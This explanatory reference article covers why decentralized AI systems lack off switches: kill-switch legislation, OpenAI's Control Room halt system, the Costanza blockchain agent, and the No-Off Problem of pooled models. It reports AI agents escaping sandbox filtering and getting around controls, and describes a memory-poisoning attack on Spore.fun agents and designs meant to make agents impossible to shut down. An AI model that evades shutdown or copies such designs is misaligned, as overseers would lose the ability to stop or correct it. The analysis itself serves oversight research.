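# The absence of an off switch in decentralized AI systems

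## What is an off switch, and when does an AI system lack one?

An off switch for an AI system is an action that one identifiable party can take to stop every running copy of the system in time to prevent harm, and to keep it stopped. The big commercial chatbots come close to having one, because a single company runs each of them on computers it owns or rents and can withdraw the service. Decentralized AI systems run on machines with many independent owners, none of whom controls the whole system, and sometimes use a blockchain to hold their money and rules. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, describes the combination as still at a very early stage. It nonetheless lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers the combination could create, and calls for research into which are realistic.

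This reference uses its own definition of an off switch, with four conditions, because experts have not agreed on one. The switch needs reach, meaning that it works on every copy of the system, including forgotten backups. It needs authority, meaning that someone may lawfully use it. It needs speed, though how much depends on the harm, since an hour is quick for a model that gives poor tax advice but far too slow for one that is emptying bank accounts. It also needs permanence, because a system that anyone can restart the next morning has only been paused. A switch can meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, a court may have the authority to stop a program it cannot find, and a hacker may be able to stop one without the authority to do so.

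### What people mean by stopping an AI

"Stopping" an AI system can mean several things. The most limited is ending a process, which is one running instance of a program. Engineers do this many times a day, and the model's files stay on the disk, so the model can be started again.

Revoking an agent's accounts stops it from acting through them but leaves its process running. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions through other software, such as sending messages or making payments.) The Axios article *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product that does this from MuleSoft, a unit of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, session or agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This works when a company issued the credentials and can cancel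 them, but cryptocurrency accounts have no such issuer. Allen and colleagues note that anyone can create one and move funds through it without registration or identification.

Shutting down every copy is much harder, because someone first has to find them all. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the US research institute RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. Existing security tools can also isolate a system if defenders know where it is running. Vermeer said that doing any of this worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

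Even after a complete sweep, the system may come back. A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters, and anyone who keeps that file and has suitable hardware can run it again. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could be made to stop working unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. But this would work only on chips that contain the mechanism. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed a licensed chip in 2024, said that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to get such a mechanism into all of them.

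People can also correct a system by retraining it, rewriting its instructions or narrowing its permissions, which changes what it does but keeps it running. Corrigibility is researchers' term for a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown from those entitled to order them. Correction matters most when many people depend on a system, because stopping it suddenly can cause harm. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School had this in mind when he described a kill switch to Hall as a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system.

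### A switch that works inside one company

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, built a central halt system in 2026 after learning how slow an ordinary stop could be. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network filtering of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first question got through, and that an employee responded within three minutes of the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically, but someone had to end it manually, roughly two and a half hours after the alert. The failure was one of speed, since OpenAI had full authority over the run and could reach it.

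OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system the company has since put in place, which can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI included it among the wider safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the steps in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Control Room tracks research jobs, including training runs, evaluations and data processing. When a monitoring system finds a problem in a job, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. Halting output can take up to 35 seconds because the permission check relies on briefly stored answers. If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the default is to refuse every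 request until service returns.

The refusal happens in the shared infrastructure. As the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 points out in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it therefore doesn't matter whether the researcher who wrote a given program remembered to include a stop function. However, the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order to stop, and people may take much longer to give it. Axios reports that under the response procedure OpenAI adopted after an earlier breach, staff must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as false within 30 minutes.

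Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, the most capable ones, and the company is extending it to other research. Customer-facing services have separate takedown procedures, according to 凤凰网. Neither arrangement could stop a copy on somebody else's computer. The switch works by keeping OpenAI's own servers from producing output. A person who had obtained a model's parameters would run them on other servers, with software that doesn't need Control Room's permission, and that copy would keep working even if OpenAI cut the power to all its machines.

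### The kill-switch debate of autumn 2026

The public argument about AI kill switches has mostly concerned systems like OpenAI's. It began in July 2026, when several OpenAI models got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded that month with the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Lieu defends the graduated design by arguing that officials now have no option between inaction and "a shutdown felt around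 the world".

In September, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, floated mandatory kill switches, days after the company's chief executive had called for slower AI progress, Hall reports. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier models, with regular tests. Senator John Kennedy proposed a rival federal bill that would leave the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it, according to Stan. The British government rejected calls for a switch (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026). After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Giella that he hoped they would advance Lieu's bill (*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Lieu, by then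 the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the new Congress sat (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

Much of the disagreement is about who should have the authority to order a shutdown. Lieu and Moran would give it to a cabinet secretary, and Kennedy would leave it with the developer. Vermeer doubts that a developer would use it, since a shutdown would lose the company money and weaken its competitive position, and told Hall that the incentives are wrong even where a switch is trivial to build. Nitzberg worries that the people in charge may have to decide before they know enough. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute rejects the metaphor, calling talk of a single switch "reductive" because so many interconnected technologies are involved.

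Both American bills assume that a company operates the system. That is a fair assumption about frontier models in 2026, which pose the immediate risk. But when a system has no operator (a party that runs it and can change or stop it), the Secretary of Homeland Security has nobody to send the order to.

### Many machines, or many owners

One objection to kill switches, which Stan relays from Bloomberg, is that large models run across data centres around the world, that engineers build these to avoid single points of failure, and that a company may not control all of them. Axios makes a similar point with the phrase "no single plug to pull". This objection combines two difficulties, distribution and decentralization. A distributed system runs on many machines, which may all belong to one owner. A decentralized system runs on machines with many independent owners, none of whom controls the whole.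 Allen and colleagues similarly define decentralization, informally, as the absence of any single entity, or small cluster of entities, with meaningful control.

A system can be distributed but not decentralized. For example, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, according to 日本時事新聞. Unplugging one machine would not have stopped them all, but a single order could have, because every agent depended on one company for its computing. Renting the computers does not change this much, and may even make the system easier to stop, since the computers' owner can also cut it off. In a decentralized system, each host (anyone whose machine runs all or part of it) can switch off only that machine. An attacker has to compromise many separate parties to gain control, which Allen and colleagues count as a security benefit, but a government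 that wants to halt the system also has to deal with many separate parties.

Whether a system is actually decentralized needs checking in each case. Many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", a phrase Allen and colleagues take from earlier work. A project may advertise thousands of hosts and still rely on one firm for its website, software updates or payments. Any such service that an identifiable party can withhold is a chokepoint, and a system with enough chokepoints has something like an off switch.

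### The technologies involved

A blockchain is a record of which many computers keep identical copies. They add entries only through a procedure for reaching agreement. Its designers aim to make it impossible for any small group to block a valid entry. Allen and colleagues observe that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, though some other blockchains have failed repeatedly.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and runs as written whenever someone calls it. Many smart contracts cannot be changed once deployed, even by their authors. Because every computer that validates the blockchain repeats each calculation, users pay a fee for each step, and heavy computation, such as running a large AI model, has to happen off the blockchain.

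A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a body that keeps its rules and funds in smart contracts. Its token holders usually govern it by voting, and those with more tokens get more votes. A DAO can therefore own and pay for things without a board or a head office, although anyone who acquires enough tokens can direct it.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a sealed part of a processor that keeps a program's data secret even from the machine's owner and can prove to an outsider which program ran. Most mobile phones contain one, and since June 2024 Nvidia has offered the feature on the H100, a chip widely used for AI. Allen and colleagues cite a speed overhead below 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and almost none for larger models. A TEE can stop a host from reading or altering the AI program on the host's own machine, but the host can still cut the machine's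 power.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can take down the original file but cannot recall copies others have already made.

A botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls without their owners' consent, often to send spam or flood websites with traffic. Botnets need not involve AI, but they are relevant here because police and security companies have long experience dismantling software that runs on many strangers' computers.

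### Three ways to lack an off switch

An AI system can lack an off switch if the rules that release its money and trigger its actions sit in a blockchain smart contract that nobody can alter. No party can then cancel those rules, and the contract stays available for as long as the blockchain operates. A judge may order the people who wrote it to stop the contract, and they may truthfully reply that they cannot. However, the contract protects only part of the system, because the model itself has to run on ordinary computers.

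A system can also lack an off switch because many hosts hold or run it. Thousands of people may each have a full copy of an open-weight model, or a fragment of a model they trained together. Alexander Long named the second situation the No-Off Problem. Each host has complete authority over one machine, but that authority doesn't reach the rest of the system. With full copies, a shutdown isn't permanent either, because a single surviving file is enough to restart the model.

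Finally, a system may copy itself faster than anyone removes it, even if every copy sits on a known machine whose owner is willing to delete it. Suppose each copy makes *b* new copies a day on average, and defenders remove a fraction *d* of all copies each day. Starting from *N* copies, there will be about *N* × e^((*b* − *d*)*t*) after *t* days, so the number grows whenever *b* is larger than *d*. For example, suppose there are 100 copies and each makes a new one every ten days. If defenders remove 5% a day, the number doubles every two weeks. If they remove 15% a day, it falls to a single copy in about three months, but the system can spread again if they miss that copy. Defenders who can remove only a fixed number of copies a day are worse off, because the longer they wait, the more new copies appear each day.

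These conditions can occur together. An agent with its funds in a smart contract could, in principle, pay many hosts to run copies of an open-weight model. Stopping it would mean dealing with the contract, the hosts and the copying all at once.

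## Can an AI agent run on a blockchain so that nobody can turn it off?

A smart contract can protect an agent's money and rules, but the model still has to run on somebody's computer. In 2026 Andrew Russell launched Costanza, an AI agent that can hire a new host each day, and advertised it as impossible to turn off. No single host can turn it off, since another can take over the next day. But Costanza still needs Google's data centres, Intel's signatures and a blockchain that one company operates, and each of those companies could interrupt it.

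### How Costanza works

Most AI agents have an owner who pays for the model's output and can stop paying. The company that supplies the model can also stop the agent by banning the account, as Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) point out in *Trustless Autonomy*. Costanza avoids both weaknesses because it uses an open-weight model, Hermes 4 70B, which requires no account with a supplier, and its smart contract pays strangers to run it.

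Russell described the daily cycle in a launch announcement that AInauten's *Show HN* reproduces. The contract offers a bounty to anyone who will run the model. Hosts bid for the job, and the lowest bid wins. The winner puts up a bond and runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed proof of which program ran and what output it gave. The host submits the output with the proof. The contract checks the proof, carries out the action the model selected and pays the bounty. A host who wins the auction but delivers nothing forfeits the bond.

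The contract needs the proof because it cannot practically rerun the model. Without the proof, a dishonest host could invent an output that sends Costanza's money to the host's account.

The model can only donate money, invest it, change the commissions paid for referrals, or do nothing. A bad choice could waste the funds, but the model cannot send an e-mail or rent a server. AInauten admires the engineering but warns that the agent is harmless only because of its rules, and that someone could write different ones.

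### The cost of silencing it

Anyone who wanted to stop Costanza from running could win the auction every day and then do nothing. They could win easily by asking for almost no payment, since they would never run the model. Their cost would be the bond, which rises by 10% for each consecutive missed day. If the starting bond is *B*, the first missed day costs *B*, the second 1.1 × *B* and the third 1.21 × *B*. The total for *n* days is *B* × (1.1^*n* − 1) ÷ 0.1, which grows as follows:

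| Days of silence | Bond on the last day (in starting bonds) | Total forfeited (in starting bonds) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 15.9 | 164 |
| 60 | 277 | 3,035 |
| 90 | 4,830 | 53,120 |

If the starting bond were $100, a week's blockade would cost about $950, a month's about $16,400 and three months' about $5.3 million. A determined individual could pay for the week and a government for the three months, but after 180 days the cost would exceed $28 billion. Forfeited bonds go to the agent, Costanza, so a month's blockade would also give it about $16,400 to spend on later bounties. The blockade would only pause the agent, because the contract keeps its funds throughout and one honest bidder is enough to start the cycle again.

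But honest bidders have to put up the same bond. After a month of silence, the bond is about 17 times its starting level, and a host hoping for a small bounty may not want to risk that much on a machine that could fail. The silence might therefore continue after the attacker stops spending. A cap on the bond would help honest hosts, but it would also make a long blockade cheaper, because the daily cost would stop rising once the bond reached the cap.

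### What Costanza still needs

The rising bond deters only people who attack through the auction. Russell acknowledges that Costanza also depends on an approved Google Cloud setup, Intel's attestation, a funded treasury and people willing to bid.

Costanza's most serious weakness is its dependence on Google. The bidders may be strangers in different countries, but they all have to rent machines from Google because the contract rejects output from anywhere else. Google could close the accounts of customers it caught running Costanza, though the TEE might make them hard to catch. It could also withdraw that type of machine, which would affect every host at once, along with every other customer who uses those machines.

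Intel has a similar power and less reason to use it. The contract accepts a proof because its signature traces back to Intel. If Intel stopped vouching for the processors, the contract would reject every output, but so would all the other software that relies on the same proofs. Intel is more likely to do this because someone discovers a security flaw than because a government objects to one agent.

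The contract runs on Base, a blockchain that the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in 2023. Coinbase operates the sequencer, which orders Base's transactions, and could leave out those addressed to Costanza. Base is built on Ethereum, a larger blockchain with many independent operators, and users can bypass the sequencer by submitting a transaction through Ethereum and waiting some hours. Coinbase could therefore delay Costanza's bids and proofs more easily than block them permanently, but a delay of hours may be enough to disrupt a daily auction.

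Even if nobody intervenes, Costanza could run out of money. It has to pay a host each time the model runs, so it needs donations or investment income. A different agent, described in Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, earned 1.11 USDC (a digital token worth about a dollar) in a month, while its server cost about $10 a day. Costanza should be cheaper to run because it needs a machine only briefly each day.

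Whether an agent can be stopped also depends on the kind of money it holds. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue the main dollar-backed tokens, can freeze those tokens and do so when sanctions require it. If an agent keeps its treasury in these tokens, an identifiable company can cut off its spending, whatever the agent's own contract allows.

The bidders are the hardest dependency to attack, because Costanza needs only one host a day. A government could forbid people to host the agent, but to stop it, the government would have to find and deter every willing host.

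### Agents that came before

Costanza's predecessors were less independent than advertised. The best known is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the artist Andy Ayrey released on Twitter in June 2024 as performance art. It posted absurd and provocative messages, asked for money and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Fans then launched a cryptocurrency called GOAT, which the chatbot endorsed. According to Hu and colleagues, the coin's total value peaked at $1 billion, and Truth Terminal was the first AI agent to become a cryptocurrency millionaire.

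Hu and colleagues describe the chatbot as managing its own account and wallet. But Ayrey considered creating a charitable trust to hold its assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development. If he could transfer the assets to trustees, he presumably already had some control over them. Twitter could also have closed the account, cutting the chatbot off from its audience and its main way of raising money.

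People following such agents had no good way to check whether a person was secretly writing the posts. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an experiment meant to solve this problem. An agent called TEE_HEE had exclusive ownership of a Twitter account and could send and receive ether, the currency of Ethereum. Its makers sealed the account's credentials and the wallet's key inside a TEE so that even they could not post as the agent or spend its money, but whoever ran the machine could still unplug it.

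Spore.fun added reproduction. In a case study quoted in *Ode to Tunnel Vision*, Hu and Rong call it a "Hunger Games for AI agents" because each agent had to earn money and reproduce or face extinction. Each agent began by issuing its own token on the Solana blockchain. It ran in a TEE on Phala, a cloud service that uses machines contributed by many different owners.

Spore.fun nevertheless had a kill switch. A developer told Hu and colleagues that if the market value of an agent's token fell for two weeks, the server would stop running that agent. Nobody had to give an order, which avoids the kind of delay OpenAI suffered in September 2026. But because the rule measures popularity, it would have shut down a harmless agent that was unprofitable and easily passed one that made money by defrauding people.

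The same developer described an attack on the experiment in which people flooded an agent's Twitter feed with messages about "Betty's token" until the agent's memory recorded the token as its own. The TEE protected the program from its host but not from the messages the program read. Allen and colleagues cite research in which a similar manipulation made agents built with ElizaOS, the toolkit behind Spore.fun, transfer assets they should have kept. Strangers can therefore still manipulate an agent after its makers have locked themselves out, which is arguably worse than the agent having no controller at all.

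### Why people build them

Hu and colleagues studied why people deliberately give up control of an AI agent. They interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying decentralized agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten public recordings, most of them from a 2025 summit on agents and Ethereum. They found interviewees by writing to known developers and asking them for more names. A sample like this can show what reasons builders give but not how common each reason is, and it probably over-represents enthusiasts.

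The main motive was distrust of other people. Cryptocurrency investors worry that a project's founders will sell their tokens and disappear, and one developer said people trust an agent that holds its own keys because "it won't be dumped". Others trusted the sealed hardware, or disliked the power that centralized companies have over their users. One interviewee said that AIs won't trick people the way humans do, but Hu and colleagues list deception among the known faults of language models.

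Some builders had practical reasons. The creator of a blockchain social app observed that people come and go, while an agent can keep carrying out a policy without anyone having to get up at 3 a.m. to approve a payment. They also valued the public record of votes and payments because it lets everyone check whether the agent did what a proposal promised. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, was more cautious, saying in a recorded talk that he wanted AI to be the engine and humans to keep hold of the steering wheel.

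Speculation seems to have mattered as well. One interviewee said that buyers treat an agent's tokens as game money they don't mind losing. Allen and colleagues report that the token of ElizaOS, which began as an AI-run investment fund, peaked at a total value of $2.7 billion, while the assets the fund managed peaked at $22.9 million. The token's peak was more than a hundred times that of the assets, so buyers were probably betting on the excitement around AI agents.

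### What worries the builders

The builders disagreed about what counts as a decentralized agent, and several doubted that existing ones qualify. A manager at a decentralized-finance company pointed out that the models do not run on the blockchain and that the agents deal with the public through centralized platforms. A game developer said that most current agents stop working when somebody cuts off their data feeds or access to outside software, but that stopping an agent with all its logic in smart contracts might require pausing the entire network. Costanza falls between these cases because its rules are in a smart contract but its model runs on rented machines.

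Several interviewees were uneasy about what they were making. One developer compared deploying such agents to storing nuclear codes in a vulnerable database. Another said it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down permanently. The creator of the social app had already seen agents post material that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete.

Responsibility was another problem. The game developer noted that nobody can punish or reward an agent as they would a human player. A different developer accepted legal responsibility for an agent because the team still controlled whether it ran. But if responsibility follows control, builders have an incentive to give up control in the hope of avoiding liability for what the agent does.

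Hu and colleagues see a dilemma, because a TEE has no kill switch unless its builders add one, but a kill switch gives somebody the central power that these agents are meant to avoid. They suggest managing agents through shared technical rules, such as a "Know Your Agent" register of each agent's behaviour. The networks that supply computing power could then restrict agents with bad records. Allen and colleagues point out that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. An agent that can empty its victims' accounts in an afternoon may not need or care about a good record after that.

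### Does blockchain access create new kinds of harm?

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2026) compare blockchains with banks. A bank can ask who a customer is, refuse a payment, freeze an account and often reverse a mistake. On a blockchain, no institution has these powers by default. Accounts carry no names, entries are permanent, and smart contracts let people trade without trusting each other.

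Marino and Juels's main example is an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and responds by launching a pyramid scheme in a smart contract. They call the resulting danger "autonomy", meaning that people may be unable to prevent the harm or undo it. The contract could go on collecting victims' money long after the agent that wrote it had stopped, so turning off the agent after the launch would not stop the scheme.

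They call the second danger "anonymity". Investigators might be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or even tell that an AI was responsible, so they would not know which system to shut down. The third, "automaticity", could help an agent hire criminals. A criminal has good reason to doubt that an anonymous client will pay, but a smart contract can guarantee payment once someone meets its conditions. Allen and colleagues, whose survey Juels co-edited, discuss contracts that pay rewards for crimes and use a language model to judge from news reports whether the crime took place. They suggest that the services supplying those judgments should refuse suspicious requests, though someone could set up a rival service that accepts them.

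Criminals already use every one of these features. Marino and Juels's best argument that an AI agent adds something new is that there may be nobody to prosecute. When police cannot delete a fraudulent contract, they can sometimes arrest the person behind it and seize the proceeds. If the agent is also decentralized, there may be nobody to arrest and no keys to seize. This argument is weaker for an agent like Truth Terminal, whose creator was well known, than for one released anonymously.

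In their position paper, Marino and Juels argue from cases and do not measure how often such harms occur. They acknowledge several exceptions. Exchanges can identify customers who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the public record of transactions helps investigators trace payments. Ethereum's operators have reversed its transaction history at least once. Some smart contracts contain "escape hatches" that allow changes. Marino and Juels also concede that better AI safety methods could reduce the danger. These exceptions suggest that harm by such an agent would often be difficult to stop, but impossible only if its designers or the agent itself had avoided all of them.

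They want developers to test agents before giving them access to cryptocurrency, and to test whether other agents can obtain access on their own. They also propose spending limits, transactions that need several approvals, reversible payments, and kill switches in the smart contracts that agents create. Wallet companies and exchanges could watch for patterns typical of AI agents, and issuers of dollar-backed tokens could demand proof of human approval for unusual payments. Allen and colleagues also propose circuit breakers, which would suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly began spending much faster than usual.

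Marino and Juels note that many of these safeguards have to be in place before the agent gets access, because it may be impossible to add them afterwards. Spending limits and kill switches therefore require the builder's cooperation, and the builders whom Hu and colleagues interviewed often wanted less human control. Checks by exchanges and token issuers look more dependable, since they work even if the agent's builder never agreed to them, but an agent can avoid those companies by using other currencies or less careful exchanges.

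### Who can change the agent?

Whether anyone can turn off an agent depends largely on who can alter it after its release. One developer in Hu and colleagues' study lets clients choose who can update an agent and start or stop it: the holder of a single key, several people who each hold a key and act together, or a DAO acting under its rules.

If an agent's creator can amend it, the creator has something close to an off switch, even if the hardware is sealed. The creator can respond to a problem quickly, and a court knows whom to order. But a thief who steals the creator's key gets the same power, and investors still have to trust the creator. Requiring several signatures for a change reduces the risk of theft and betrayal. The creator of the social app suggested a group of "counselors" who could approve an agent's upgrades or freeze it.

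If amending the agent requires a DAO vote, members can still vote to stop it, but no individual can do so alone. Allen and colleagues note that these votes favour large token holders, have low turnout and are easy to buy. Some DAOs give more weight to members who have held their position for longer, which discourages sudden takeovers but also prevents quick decisions. Members who own the agent's tokens also have a reason to keep it running, because they would lose money by shutting it down, much as a company would by withdrawing its own model. To avoid the delay of a vote, some blockchain projects give a few people an emergency pause key, which restores some central control.

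If nobody can amend an agent, nobody can use a stolen key or pressure on its creator to change it, but nobody can correct its mistakes either. The contracts of Tornado Cash, a service for concealing the origin of cryptocurrency, kept working after the US government imposed sanctions in 2022. But an AI agent relies more than such a contract does on things outside the blockchain, and those things change.

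Costanza relies on approved hardware, which makes it difficult to ensure that nobody can turn it off. If nobody can update the list of approved setups, Google could end the agent permanently by retiring the machines it uses, perhaps without knowing that Costanza exists. If somebody can update the list, the agent can move to another supplier, but that person might also be able to approve a different program or stop the agent by removing every setup from the list.

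## Can anyone halt a model that thousands of people hold or run together?

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once strangers have copied it. A model that many hosts run together, each holding only a piece, could be easier to shut down permanently, because no single host would have enough of it to restart it. But the hosts would have to leave at about the same time, and Alexander Long, who named the No-Off Problem, expects the income from a valuable model to keep them from leaving. The problem was still largely hypothetical in 2026, since at least one identifiable party could probably have stopped each of the largest training runs.

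### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released an open-weight model called WizardLM-2, then took it down about a day later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Microsoft could delete the files from its own pages, but other people had already downloaded them and soon posted copies elsewhere, the technology news site 404 Media reported.

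Websites that host models can remove copies when a developer asks, which makes a withdrawn model harder to find, but they cannot delete the files on their users' computers. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy and each is 99% likely to delete it on request. The chance that all of them do is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so at least one copy would almost certainly survive, and its owner could share it again.

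The developer may also have no legal right to make people delete their copies. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Covenant AI trained a model of that name on the computers of outside participants, who earned rewards for their work, and published it under the Apache licence. That licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer cannot revoke it. Even if Covenant AI had a list of everyone who had downloaded the model, it could not use its copyright to make them delete it.

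Large models need expensive hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 gigabytes, far more than the graphics card in an ordinary gaming computer can hold. This limits how many people can run a copy at full speed, but not how many can store one.

### A model that nobody holds in full

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposed a different way to share a model. Under Protocol Learning, many people train a model together over the internet and own it jointly, but each holds only a piece. Long founded Pluralis Research, a company building such systems.

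Long expects companies to stop giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, because they cannot recover the money. He doesn't think volunteers could take over. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had at its peak about one three-hundredth of the computing capacity that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. But people will contribute far more if somebody pays them. Long estimates that Bitcoin's paid network drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as all the chips in Meta's plan would draw. Bitcoin's machines can't be used to train AI, so the comparison shows only how much people will invest for a reward.

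Contributors to Long's system would earn credentials in proportion to the computing they supplied. A credential would let its holder use the finished model or sell that access. The scheme works only if there is no other way to get the model. If one contributor could assemble a full copy, that person could run it more cheaply in a data centre, and the credentials would lose their value.

Splitting the model is not enough to prevent theft, because a thief could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every piece. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that keeps changing the pieces so that those collected at different times don't fit together. Suppose one piece ends by multiplying its data by a matrix *A*, a grid of numbers, and the next piece begins by multiplying by a matrix *B*. The system picks a random matrix *T*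 and replaces *A* with *AT* and *B* with *T*⁻¹*B*, where *T*⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes *T*. The product is still *AB*, so the model behaves as before. But an old *A* no longer matches a new *B*, and the system discards each *T* after using it.

Long and colleagues tried this on two small models, with 0.5 billion and about 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 such changes, the models performed almost exactly as before, and making a change every 30 seconds slowed their answers by about 3%. The researchers then attacked their own defence by training mismatched pieces to work together, which took at least 60% of the text needed to train a model from scratch. This falls short of the standard Long set in 2024, that stealing a model should cost more than training a new one, but 60% of the cost of training a frontier model is still a great deal of money.

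This defence also affects whether a shutdown would last. If nobody has the whole model, nobody can restart it from a forgotten hard drive, as someone could with WizardLM-2. A pooled model could therefore meet the condition of permanence, which an open-weight model fails. This would not hold if somebody kept a backup of every piece, or if the model was originally released with open weights. Petals, a volunteer network that Long describes, splits existing models among its hosts and has run one with 70 billion parameters. Closing Petals would not remove that model's original files from circulation.

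### The No-Off Problem

Long calls the No-Off Problem the most significant long-term risk of his proposal. A few people at a company can order the power to its servers cut. A pooled model keeps running as long as the remaining hosts have enough computing power and together hold every piece of the model. Long writes that stopping it would require all participants to withdraw their machines within a short time. This overstates the difficulty, since the model would fail once any one piece had no host, but nobody could order even the hosts of a single piece to leave.

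Paying hosts makes the model harder to halt, because a host who leaves gives up income, and the more capable the model is, the more income is lost. If hosts began leaving because they believed the model was dangerous, the most worried would go first, and their departure could raise the rewards for those who stayed or attract newcomers. Long adds that a model able to influence people might recruit new hosts itself, and that it would not have to be conscious to do so.

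A pooled model is hard to restart because no one can extract it. This also protects the hosts' income from running it, which gives them a reason never to stop it. If anyone could extract the model, the hosts would have little income to protect, but no one could recall the copies.

Long identifies one emergency measure. A government or a wealthy opponent that didn't mind losing money could keep joining the system and submitting bad work until the training failed, much like the auction blockade against Costanza. It would lose money because of how the system can check work. Contributors get paid, so some will try to submit false results without doing the computing. To discourage this, a system can take a deposit from each contributor, recheck a sample of the work and destroy the deposits of those it catches, so that cheating loses money on average.

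Better checking would remove this option. If contributors had to prove their work was correct, using a method that was nearly perfect and took little computation, the system could reject bad work before it did damage. Long thinks the only remaining way to intervene might then be physical, such as cutting communications. He wrote in 2024 that no such proof was practical for frontier models. One obstacle is that different computers round numbers slightly differently, so two honest contributors can get different answers from the same calculation. Developers have good reason to solve this, because such proofs would also keep out cheats and vandals.

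Sabotage of this kind would be a poor off switch because it could only stop a model from improving; a version that already worked would keep working. To stop that version, opponents would also have to corrupt its answers to users, and honest hosts could detect that by comparing results.

### How many hosts would have to leave?

Whether a model keeps working depends heavily on which hosts leave. Suppose a model has 50 pieces, each held by ten different hosts, for 500 hosts in all. The model works as long as every piece has at least one host. If each host independently has a 50% chance of leaving, the chance that all ten hosts of a given piece leave is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. The chance that all 50 pieces survive is (1 − 0.5^10)^50, or about 95%. The next table gives the same calculation for other cases, including 20 hosts per piece.

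| Share of hosts that leave | Chance the model survives, 10 hosts per piece | Chance the model survives, 20 hosts per piece |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | more than 99.9% |
| 60% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 24% | 96% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 56% |
| 90% | less than 0.1% | 0.2% |

With ten hosts per piece, the model easily survives the loss of half its hosts but has only a 0.3% chance of surviving the loss of 80%. With twenty hosts per piece, that chance rises to 56%. A campaign that persuaded most hosts to quit might therefore fail to stop the model, and its organizers could not tell in advance how close they were to succeeding.

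A government that knew which hosts held which piece could stop the model at once by removing only the ten hosts of a single piece, or 2% of the total. But the design might make that information hard to get. Long and colleagues suggest assigning hosts to pieces at random, without telling them which piece they have. This is meant to frustrate thieves, but it could also frustrate investigators.

The government would also have to act quickly, because if the ten hosts left one at a time, the system could copy the piece to new hosts before the last one had gone. Pluralis's own training run, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), shows that this kind of repair works. Over 40 days, contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the training continued throughout. The system assigned each newcomer to a piece that was short of hosts, and the newcomer downloaded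 that piece from backups Pluralis kept in cloud storage. Anyone trying to stop such a system would have to deal with the backups too.

Real hosts would not leave independently of one another, although the table's figures are calculated as if they would. A fall in the price of the token they are paid in, or a new law in a country where many of them live, could drive out many at once. One company might also own all ten machines that hold a given piece of the model without the other participants knowing. Either would make the model more fragile than the table indicates.

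### How far has decentralized training come?

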